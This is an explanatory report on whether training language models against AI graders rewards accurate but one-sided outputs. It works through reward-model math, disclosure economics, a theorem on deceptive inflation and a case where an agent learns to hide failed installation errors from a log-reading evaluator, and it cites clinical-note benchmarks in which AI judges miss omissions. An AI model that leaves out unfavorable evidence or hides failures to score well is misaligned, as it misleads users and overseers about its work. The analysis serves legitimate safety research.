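# Does training against language-model graders favor outputs that show the good evidence and leave out the rest?

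## What is a language-model grader, and when is an output selectively complete?

A language-model grader is an AI system that scores the text another AI system writes. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use graders to refine a model after it has learned to produce fluent text. The model writes answers, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Much of the appeal is that graders cost less than human labelers. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he continues to revise, that as of 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more and a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

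Suppose a developer asks a model to summarize five clinical trials of a supplement for anxiety. The supplement did better than a placebo in three trials but not in the other two. The model writes a paragraph that correctly reports the three favorable trials, with their sample sizes and effects, and leaves out the other two. The grader receives only the request and the paragraph. Because every sentence is true and the paragraph reads like a finished answer, it might score as well as a summary of all five trials. Whether training would favor such paragraphs depends on how scores change a model.

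### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round the policy receives a prompt and samples several outputs, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The grader gives every output a number, the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that the developers want and cannot measure directly. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters. In Lambert's account the adjustment has this shape:

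Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, assigns to that output. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. Ψ measures how good y was, commonly as its score minus the average score. If four summaries score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so the update raises the first summary's probability, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the last two. Training repeats this update over thousands of batches or more.

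Quality enters the formula only through Ψ. If the grader scores the three-trial summary slightly above a five-trial one, the loop makes the three-trial summary more common, whatever the two missing trials found. The grader also usually gives the whole output a single score. A missing trial leaves no words to penalize, so the loop can discourage the omission only if the grader gives the entire summary a lower score.

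### Kinds of grader

A learned reward model is a language model. Labelers mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fine-tune the model on many such pairs until its scores predict the labelers' choices. In the usual (Bradley–Terry) form, the probability that a labeler prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r_a − r_b), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the labelers consistently overlooked something, the reward model has no data to learn it from.

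A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that a developer instructs to give a verdict, without any special training. Lambert reprints the prompt behind MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chatbots. The prompt's instructions are to consider accuracy, depth and level of detail, among other things, and not to be swayed by length. The template has slots for the user's question and two answers, but not for documents the assistants may have consulted.

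A rubric verifier works through a weighted checklist, the rubric. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use for their experiments, a language model returns g = 1 for each criterion that the output meets and g = 0 for each that it does not. Desirable properties carry positive weights w and undesirable ones negative weights, and the reward is

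R = [ Σ(w>0) w·g + Σ(w<0) |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

A rubric for the supplement summary might give 4 points for stating the size of the effect, 2 for giving sample sizes and −2 for recommending a dose. The three-trial summary recommends no dose and earns 8 points out of 8. If the rubric also gave 4 points for reporting any trial without a benefit, the same summary would earn 8 out of 12, or 0.67. The types of grader overlap in practice. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric system so that a prompted judge, a verifier or a reward model can score each criterion.

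Human raters can also grade outputs, but they are expensive, so they usually just label the data used to train a reward model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Bias is the greater worry in training because it can push the policy in the same direction every round.

The developer decides whether any of these graders receives the source material. If the five trial reports are in the prompt and the developer passes the whole prompt to the grader, the grader has them. If the policy found the reports with a search tool and the developer passes on only the question and the final answer, the grader's input doesn't show that there were five. A rubric can supply the missing information indirectly. Lambert reproduces a prompt for generating science rubrics that includes a reference answer and an instruction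 to write "essential" criteria, meaning facts whose omission invalidates a response. But even a grader that has the material may not use it well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI judges of clinical notes are especially bad at noticing omissions.

### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

A grader can shape what users read even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n outputs, scores them and returns the top one, without changing the model's parameters. Suppose one in five of a model's summaries omits the unfavorable trials, and the grader always ranks such summaries above complete ones. A single draw is then selective 20% of the time, the best of 4 is selective 59% of the time, and the best of 16 is selective 97% of the time. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the top-scoring outputs, a method called rejection sampling, which makes the model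 itself more likely to produce outputs the grader scores highly.

Reinforcement learning, the loop described above, can carry a policy a long way from its starting point. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. Training then maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

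where r is the proxy reward, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy and β sets the strength of the restraint. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly. It takes each output's old probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

That solution makes the effect on the trial example easy to compute. If the starting policy writes selective summaries 20% of the time and complete ones 80%, and the grader scores the selective ones 0.2 higher, the selective share rises to 29% with β = 0.4 and to 65% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the move is an improvement. It most strongly discourages text that the starting policy would almost never produce, such as high-scoring gibberish, whereas a fluent and accurate account of three trials is text the starting policy already produces.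 When Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, its effect on quality resembled that of stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

### Goodhart's law

Restraint is needed because of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops measuring well when people start to aim at it. For graders, this means that a policy can keep gaining proxy reward after its true quality has begun to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but those higher scores no longer mean it is closer to the goal. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and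 does badly on new ones.

Simple random error in a grader would not be enough to cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy reward equals true quality X plus independent noise Z. Picking outputs with high scores then means picking lucky errors along with good work, and if both quantities follow a normal distribution, true quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in the score:

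Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

With equal variances, only half of the apparent gain is real, but more optimization still helps. Goodhart channels cause more serious trouble. These are specific, systematic differences between proxy reward and true quality that optimization can exploit.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric-based grader can produce such a gap. In verifier failure, the verifier marks a criterion as met when stronger graders judge it unmet. For instance, a rubric might ask for the results of all five trials, and the verifier might accept three. In a rubric-design limitation, the verifier applies every criterion correctly, but no criterion covers something that matters, such as whether any trial found no benefit. Either problem could let an omission go unpenalized, but a better verifier would help only with the first.

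### Selectively complete outputs

An output is selectively complete if it meets three conditions:

- **Accuracy:** its claims are accurate.
- **Availability:** relevant unfavorable evidence was available to the policy.
- **Consequence:** a reader who takes the output as sufficient would reach a different conclusion if it included that evidence.

The three-trial paragraph is selectively complete because its reader concludes that the supplement works, while a reader of all five results would conclude that the evidence is mixed. If each trial counts as one relevant fact, the paragraph has a precision of 100%, because all its claims are correct, and a coverage of 60%, because it includes three of the five facts.

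People also mislead one another with statements that are each literally true, which is called paltering. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort misleading outputs by mechanism into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. A selectively complete output involves both omission and pragmatic distortion. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, all test fabrication, 18% test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. They argue that omission is hard to test because the tester must first specify what the model should have included. The consequence condition raises the same difficulty. It is easy to apply to five trials of equal standing, but two competent reviewers of two hundred uneven studies could disagree about which ones a fair summary may leave out.

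A fabricated claim, such as "all five trials found a benefit," is false, and anyone with the sources can catch it by checking that sentence. A few words can separate fabrication from selective omission, as when "three trials found a benefit," which is true, becomes "every trial so far has found a benefit," which is false.

A legitimately short summary does not meet the consequence criterion for selective completeness, because restoring what it omits would not normally change the reader's overall view of the evidence. For example, "Three of five trials found a benefit" omits the doses, the sample sizes and every detail of the two unfavorable trials, but adding them would not normally change that view. Length is a poor guide, since even a ten-page review can be selectively complete.

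An open refusal withholds all five trials, but the reader knows they have learned nothing about the supplement and can look elsewhere. The consequence condition excludes this case because the condition applies to a reader who takes the output as sufficient. Partial disclosure is harder to classify. "Here are some of the trials" may alert a careful reader that others are missing, but a hurried reader may not notice, so classifying it requires evidence about what readers infer.

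If a policy omits evidence because it never had it, the output does not meet the availability condition. A policy that received only the three favorable reports could write the selective summary word for word. Shi and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity when a model claims that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the relevant information. It may have mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's belief would serve. Because the text is identical in every case, an investigator needs a record of the information available to the policy to identify a selectively complete output, including its prompt, the documents it retrieved and the results of any code it ran. It is much harder to establish what a model learned in its initial training,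 but experimenters can avoid this difficulty by putting the unfavorable evidence in the prompt.

### Why the definition leaves out intent

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) requires a deceiver to intentionally cause another agent's decision, although it infers intent from behavior and allows true statements and strategic omission as means. *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by its causal effects, as a signal systematically inducing false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaler's favor. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a behavioral definition but applies a stricter test. Its automated monitor reads a model's reasoning as well as its answer and flags a response only if there is evidence of an attempt to mislead. A selectively complete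 summary would pass that monitor if the model's reasoning contained no such evidence.

The training loop is a good reason to leave intent out of the definition. Each update responds to the score, so it can reinforce a selective summary whether the omission arose from chance, habit or something like a plan. The reader is misinformed in each case. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that misleading behavior can do practical harm without an intentionally deceptive mechanism behind it, and that a broad definition is useful for classifying risks. But it objects that such a definition is too coarse to explain why a model misleads. This is a real drawback, because the cause affects the remedy. Shi and colleagues expect a better training signal to reduce misleading outputs that are side effects of training, whereas outputs that a model selects to advance a goal would call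 for constraints on its objectives. A developer cannot tell which remedy to try from a count of selectively complete outputs alone.

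## Why might a grader that overlooks omissions reward selective output?

A grader can encourage one-sided writing even if nobody designed it to prefer one-sided writing. All it takes is for unfavorable evidence to cost an output more points when it appears than when it is missing. The argument that training will tend to have this effect has four premises:

1. The policy has some control over which evidence its output shows.
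2. The grader does not lower the score for evidence that is missing.
3. Selective outputs therefore score higher than complete ones.
4. Training turns those higher scores into a general habit.

The policy can't leave evidence out if the developer fixes the contents of the output. A form with a compulsory field for each of the five supplement trials prevents omissions, and so does software that attaches every test log automatically. But most summaries, recommendations and progress reports allow selection. The policy can omit evidence without planning to, because some drafts will happen to mention the two unfavorable trials and others won't.

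A grader can penalize missing evidence if it compares the output with the trial reports or a reference answer. Without them, it could still assume that any missing evidence is unfavorable.

A grader that overlooks omissions rewards selective output only if including the unfavorable evidence would have lowered the score. This is most plausible when a policy reports on its own work, since a coding assistant that admits to a failed test gives the grader a reason to mark the code down. It is less clear for the supplement summary. The grader is scoring the summary, not the supplement, so an unfavorable trial might not lower the score. It would if the grader favored firm conclusions, or agreement with a user who hopes the supplement works. If the grader instead favored length, detail or visible balance, the two extra trials would raise the score and training would encourage the policy to include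 them.

The last premise fails if the policy learns something narrow, such as leaving out unfavorable trials only for supplements, or if other parts of its training teach it to mention limitations unprompted. Only experiments can show how far such habits spread. Best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on this premise, because it applies the grader directly to the outputs that users see.

### How a skeptical receiver forces disclosure

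Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than the buyers and may stay silent but may not lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The label "at least six apples" would be true of any box with six or more. But a seller with seven apples could charge more by writing "at least seven", so buyers conclude that a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Buyers pay only for the worst quality consistent with the label, so the seller does best to state the true number.

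Economists call this process unraveling. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains that whenever sellers of different quality make the same vague statement, at least one of them would gain by revealing more. Once that seller does, the remaining group looks worse, and this continues until nobody is hiding their quality.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a situation closer to that of a policy with several findings. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman has withheld something, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes the missing data are very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything. In another version of the game, he reports the most favorable data and withholds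 the rest, so full disclosure depends on the conditions.

Training could have the same result even if the policy followed none of this reasoning. If a grader treated every omission as if it hid the worst possible evidence, complete outputs would score at least as well as selective ones, so training would not favor omission.

### A grader that averages what it sees

The opposite extreme is a receiver who takes the visible evidence at face value. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, model a receiver who averages the evidence on display, together with a fixed starting value, as if nobody had selected it. Two advocates choose what to display, one hoping to raise the average and the other to lower it. If the current average is a, adding an item of value X and weight v changes it by

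v · (X − a) / (total weight, including the new item)

Adding X raises the score only if X is above the current average. A mildly favorable result can therefore lower the score of an output that already contains very favorable ones.

Suppose a policy has five findings about its own work, worth +3, +2, 0, −2 and −3, and the grader scores the work by estimating their average. The table compares three ways of handling missing findings. The last two require the grader to know that there are five findings.

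| Findings shown | Average of visible findings | Each missing finding counts as 0 | Each missing finding counts as −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best four | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Best three | 1.67 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Best two | 2.5 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Best one | 3 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The averaging grader gives its lowest score to the complete account and its highest to a single finding. The skeptical grader in the last column counts each missing finding as −3, the same inference as in Grossman's example of the unlabeled box. The best two findings then score (3 + 2 − 3 − 3 − 3) / 5 = −0.8, and no selection beats the complete account. Dropping only the −3 finding leaves the score unchanged because the grader fills the gap with the same value.

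A grader can detect omissions and still reward them. In the middle column, the grader detects that three findings are missing but treats them as neutral, so the best two score 1, against 0 for all five. A more pessimistic grader could still leave an incentive to omit. The three omitted findings average −1.67, so a grader that assigns −1.67 to each would correctly score that selection at 0. But the policy could then show the best three and score 0.33. In this example, omitting findings stops raising the score only when the grader treats each missing finding as at least as bad as the worst one.

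Cao and Sun also consider a receiver who partly corrects for missing evidence by filling each empty slot with a fixed neutral value, which gets less weight than real evidence. Advocates in this model still show some items and withhold others. Cao and Sun call their averaging rule a simplification, because the experiments they cite show that people are not skeptical enough about selected evidence, but not that people ignore selection entirely.

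Their setting also has features that most language-model training lacks. In the main version of their model, when an advocate withholds an item, the attention that item would have received is lost. In their example, a fifth of the observations are worth 9 and the rest are worth 4, so the true average is 5. If both sides get equal attention and there are enough observations that the starting value hardly matters, the receiver's average is also 5, even though each side shows only what helps it. If advocates can instead move unused attention to the items they do show, the 9s and the 4s get equal attention, and the receiver's average is 6.5.

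A written summary resembles this second arrangement, because leaving out a trial gives the remaining trials a larger share of the page. A policy also usually has no opponent to present the other side, so nothing lowers the average again. A prior expectation would moderate the effect. If the averaging grader also counted a starting value of 0 with the weight of one finding, the best single finding would score 1.5 and the best two would score 1.67. The highest-scoring summary would then include two good results, so it would still be selective but more believable than a summary with only one.

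### What gets in the way of skepticism

A skeptical grader has to know that something is missing. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies senders who can drop observations from a large dataset but cannot invent any. If the receiver knows how much data the sender started with, attempts to mislead unravel as in the apple example. If the receiver is unsure, senders with plenty of data and bad news can drop observations until their evidence looks like a smaller dataset with good news. They have more room to do this when the receiver is more uncertain about the amount of data. Senders who really have a small or favorable dataset are worse off, because they disclose everything and the receiver still doubts them.

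In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2022) describes the same difficulty with hedge funds. A new fund trades privately before it opens to outside investors, who don't know when the private period began. Its manager can start the published record after a run of poor returns, and even a long record can't prove that nothing came before it. The investors in Jiang's model know this and discount what they see, but some concealment remains.

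A grader that receives only a question and a final answer is in a similar position to those investors. Suppose it sees the findings +3 and +2 and assigns probability p to the policy having found only those two. Otherwise it assumes three more findings, each worth −3. Its expected score is

2.5p − 0.8(1 − p)

which is above 0 whenever p is greater than about 24%. At p = 50%, the selective output scores 0.85 and beats the complete account of all five findings. An honest policy that found only two results also scores 0.85 instead of the 2.5 it deserves. Both figures are illustrative, but they show the cost of skepticism under uncertainty, which lets some selective outputs through and penalizes some honest ones.

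Ali and colleagues list further obstacles to unraveling, including the cost of disclosure and the presence of naive receivers. A word limit is one such cost. In a 200-word answer, a detail may be missing only because it was less important than the others, so a grader that treated every gap as bad news would penalize good editing. Their own model covers cases where a sender has nothing to gain by revealing everything, such as a buyer whose seller would respond by charging the most she would pay. A cap on the score can have a similar effect. The three-trial summary already earned 8 out of 8 points under its rubric, so adding the other two trials could not raise its score.

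### From false claims to omissions

Real graders fall somewhere between complete neglect and extreme skepticism, and they may catch some faults more often than others. That difference can change the kind of fault that training produces. Consider a false claim and an omission that each add 3 points to an output's score and each cost 6 points if the grader catches them. If the grader catches a fault with probability q, its expected net gain is

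3 − 6q

If, for illustration, the grader detects 80% of false claims and 25% of omissions, a false claim loses 1.8 points on average and an omission gains 1.5. Training would then push the policy away from fabrication and toward omission. Raising the detection rate for false claims to 95% would increase the average loss from a false claim but leave the average gain from an omission unchanged.

With these point values, the grader would have to catch at least half of all omissions to stop omission from raising the expected score. The developer could instead raise the penalty. At 12 points, omission would break even if the grader caught it 25% of the time. But if the grader also mistook 10% of legitimately short summaries for selective ones, those summaries would lose 1.2 points on average. The policy might then add detail only to avoid the penalty.

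Lambert's formula for the KL penalty shows how far such differences in score would move a policy. A smaller β means stronger optimization, which moves the policy further in whichever direction the grader errs. For example, if a policy initially writes selective outputs 20% of the time and they score 1 point higher than complete ones, their share rises to 65% at β = 0.5 and to 93% at β = 0.25. With the skeptical grader's −0.8 for the best two findings, the same policy would write that selective output only about 5% of the time at β = 0.5.

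Combining this formula with the detection rates shows how training can change the mix of faults. Suppose a policy initially produces 60% complete outputs, 20% selective ones and 20% with a false claim, with scores of 0, +1.5 and −1.8 respectively, and let β = 1. After training, false claims fall from 20% to about 2% of outputs, while selective outputs rise from 20% to about 59%. A developer who tracked only false claims would see a large improvement, even though the share of misleading outputs had grown from 40% to 61%.

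These numbers are based on the assumptions that the two faults are alternative ways to gain the same points and that the starting policy already produces both. Either assumption could fail in practice. An omission can't replace some false claims, such as an invented citation when the prompt demands a citation.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the examples so far, the grader overlooks omissions by a fixed rule. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) derive a similar problem from a difference between what the policy and its evaluator see. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of outputs. In one of their examples, ChatGPT consults web pages and users rate its answer without seeing those pages.

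In their model, a sequence s contains everything that happens during a task, and G(s) is its true value. The policy sees every state. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s), forms beliefs about which sequences could have produced them, and rates the observations by their expected value under those beliefs:

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to sequence s′ after seeing the observations O(s). The evaluator compares pairs of observations, and the probability of preferring one over the other is a logistic function of the difference in their expected values, as in an ordinary reward model. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. It therefore trains the policy to maximize J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's behavior, although the developer wants to maximize J, the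 average of G.

Two kinds of error separate these averages. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Writing E⁺ and E⁻ for their averages under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The evaluator overestimates the policy's work by more, and the policy looks better overall.
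- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The policy corrects an unfavorable impression but does worse work in the process.

To illustrate overjustification, they describe a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. A fifteen-minute update would leave time to plan the next steps. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor gets a more accurate picture, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

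The theorem compares π*, a truly optimal policy, with π_obs, a policy that is optimal according to the evaluator. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that π_obs is not truly optimal and that π* is not optimal according to the evaluator. Under those conditions, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The result follows from the definitions. For any policy,

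J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so its J_obs − J is larger. Because this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, π_obs must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than π*. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that must install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its graphics chips, while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely rates such a log fairly well, so the agent learns to hide errors. Every line of the resulting log is accurate, but it omits the failed installation,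 which makes it a selectively complete output if the evaluator takes it as sufficient.

The other example involves NumPy, a numerical library that by default prints no message when it installs successfully. If the evaluator tends to interpret silence as a skipped installation, the policy learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. If the evaluator is too quick to assume that silence means success, the policy learns to skip the installation, since that also produces no message. In simulations with a synthetic evaluator, the CUDA policy switched behavior exactly at the predicted points, and the NumPy policy did so with four exceptions.

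Making the evaluator more suspicious of silence would help with the hidden errors in one example, but it can also produce unnecessary detail, as in the other. The theorem implies that if training against a partly blind evaluator goes wrong, the policy will look better than it is, or give up real performance to avoid looking worse than it is. It doesn't imply that such training always leads to omission.

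The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the observations and reasons perfectly about its environment, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Disclosure theory makes a similar assumption, that buyers correctly anticipate what a seller would hide. A grader that stays fixed during training cannot adjust its expectations as the policy changes.

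Suppose that at the start of training, 60% of the outputs that show only the findings +3 and +2 come from policy runs that found nothing else, with a true value of 2.5. The other 40% come from runs with all five findings, with a true value of 0. A score of 1.5 is then correct on average. But a complete account of the five findings scores only 0, so training makes selective outputs more common. If the share from runs that found nothing else falls to 20%, the correct average falls to 0.5, but a fixed grader still gives 1.5. Retraining the grader on recent outputs would reduce the error, but a selective output would still score 0.5, which is higher than the 0 for a complete account.

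Another possible remedy is to model what the evaluator can see. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs in four test configurations. This informed version found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The informed version failed in one CUDA configuration, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the evaluator would value one over the other. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous there too.

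The proof does not require a human evaluator, and the authors extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. But the theorem describes perfect optimization with unlimited data, and it cannot be used to predict how large the errors will be. The authors also acknowledge that real people do not calculate expected values over everything that might have happened, and a language-model judge might not either.

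### Proxies that leave something out

In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator values the right things but can't see all of them. A grader using a rubric can instead see everything but have no criterion for something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a system optimizes a goal that covers only some of what people value.

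In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can't increase all of them forever. The system's proxy goal includes only J of the L attributes. Their first theorem shows that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum possible value. If any of them were higher, the system could improve its proxy score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

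A content recommendation system illustrates the model. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best balance gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, those two reach about 7.1 each while the other two fall to their minimum of zero, and total utility is only 14.1. In a simulation that starts with high diversity and well-being, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

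Reaching the minimum isn't always harmful, as the authors point out, since the attribute may not matter very much. Their second theorem identifies when serious loss is certain. It has two conditions:

- **Limits to worthwhile trade-offs:** pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, whatever that utility level is.
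- **A low enough minimum:** at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

When the first condition holds, continued optimization will drive utility to or below any chosen level, however bad, if the minimum is low enough. When it doesn't hold, one can construct a proxy and a path of improvement that repeatedly return to an acceptable level of utility.

A length-limited report fits much of this model. If the rubric rewards clear, well-supported conclusions but has no criterion for contrary evidence, every sentence about an unfavorable trial takes space from material that would earn points. The first theorem suggests that contrary evidence would disappear. The second is harder to apply, because a report cannot contain less than zero contrary evidence. Whether omitting all of it would cause serious harm depends on the subject. In a report on a supplement, omitting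 evidence of liver injury could do serious harm, unlike omitting a minor qualification about the supplement's taste.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. A system could hold the attributes missing from its goal at their current values, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or people could revise the goal as the system works, choosing at each step the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they require. They prove that this second remedy produces steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. For a rubric, it would mean checking recent outputs for whatever has started to disappear and adding a criterion for it before training continues.

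In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, contrary evidence disappears because it competes for space. With an averaging grader, including that evidence lowers the score even when there is plenty of room. Developers could distinguish these causes by removing the length limit and continuing training. Omissions caused by competition for space should become less common, while those caused by averaging should remain.

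## Do language-model graders miss omissions more often than false statements?

In most tests that compare the two faults directly, language-model graders miss omissions more often than false statements. The most detailed comparison is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 study of clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write up the doctor's note. Three published audits attribute between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes to omission. The standard check on these drafts is a language-model judge that reads the transcript alongside the note. The study is a demanding test of the argument's second premise because the transcript contains the evidence that the note leaves out.

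The researchers have a commercial interest in the result. They build evaluation tools at a company called Composo, one of the judges they tested comes from their own product, and they designed the detection method they recommend. They have released their prompts and nearly all of the judges' outputs, so others can check the work.

### Notes with a known gap

To test whether a judge notices an omission, researchers need a note known to lack a particular fact. Clinicians' notes were a poor standard of completeness. The team used language models to audit 98 of them from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy between every note and its transcript. The notes averaged about 11 discrepancies in one collection and 7 in the other.

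The researchers therefore started from the transcripts. A model listed the facts that each consultation established, three more model checks reviewed the list, and the researchers used it to repair the note. On 27 consultations for which people had already written lists, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers then copied each repaired note and introduced a single error, either by removing a fact or by adding or altering one.

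Removing facts from the clinical notes was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of models from two families accepted 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. The main results use 495 of these pairs, including 293 with an omission. In 150 of those 293, the omitted fact is completely missing from the note. In 86, part of it remains, and in 57, the note restates it elsewhere.

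### How eight judges scored them

The main measure is paired discrimination. The judge scores the two notes in a pair separately, and the researchers calculate

(share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower) + ½ · (share of ties)

A judge that always noticed the error would get 1. A judge that ignored it would get 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

The eight judge designs combine three choices. The researchers ask the judge only whether the transcript supports everything in the note (faithfulness), or also whether anything important is missing (completeness). They ask for either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. They either ask once, or ask eight times and average the answers in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones.

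| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
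| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Every judge design did far better on added or altered facts than on omitted ones. The best design scored only 0.683 even on omissions that the benchmark rates as critical, such as a missing drug allergy.

The researchers treat paired discrimination as an upper limit on usefulness, because a clinic checking a new note has no complete copy to compare it with. But paired discrimination is the more relevant measure for this report's question, because training compares the scores of several outputs for the same prompt, and some may be more complete than others.

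It also shows that these judges are close to indifferent to omissions but do not prefer them. When the judges scored each note once, on faithfulness and completeness together, the two notes tied in 63% of omission pairs. The complete note won in 27% and the incomplete one in 10%. A policy that dropped facts at random would usually lose no points and occasionally lose some. These tests do not measure whether leaving out unfavorable evidence would gain points in some other way.

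The gap appears across prompts and models. Seven of the eight other judges the researchers tried showed it, and it persisted when they reran two of the designs with a Google Gemini model instead of an OpenAI GPT model. With Gemini, the two designs scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered facts, but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The strong results on false statements also have outside support, since the best design scored 0.827 on medical texts whose errors physicians had labeled independently. The omission results have no such check, so they depend more on how the benchmark was built.

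### Why rewording and voting failed

Telling the judge to look for omissions made it flag more notes of every kind, without making it much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. For the yes/no judge that answers once, adding completeness to the prompt raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, and the share of complete notes from 8.9% to 31.8%.

Asking the judge eight times increased paired discrimination by only 0.036 on average. Repetition can cancel random mistakes, but it helps little when the judge misses the same omission every time.

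The prompt for Composo's own judge stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction changed the judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556. This was the only wording change that increased detection without increasing false alarms, but the judge's performance was still close to chance. The researchers also used an optimizer that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but its gains disappeared on consultations that were not used in the optimization.

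Their explanation is that an omission leaves the judge no sentence to check. A judge can compare a false sentence in the note with the transcript. To find a missing fact, it must first identify the fact and then confirm that it appears nowhere in the note.

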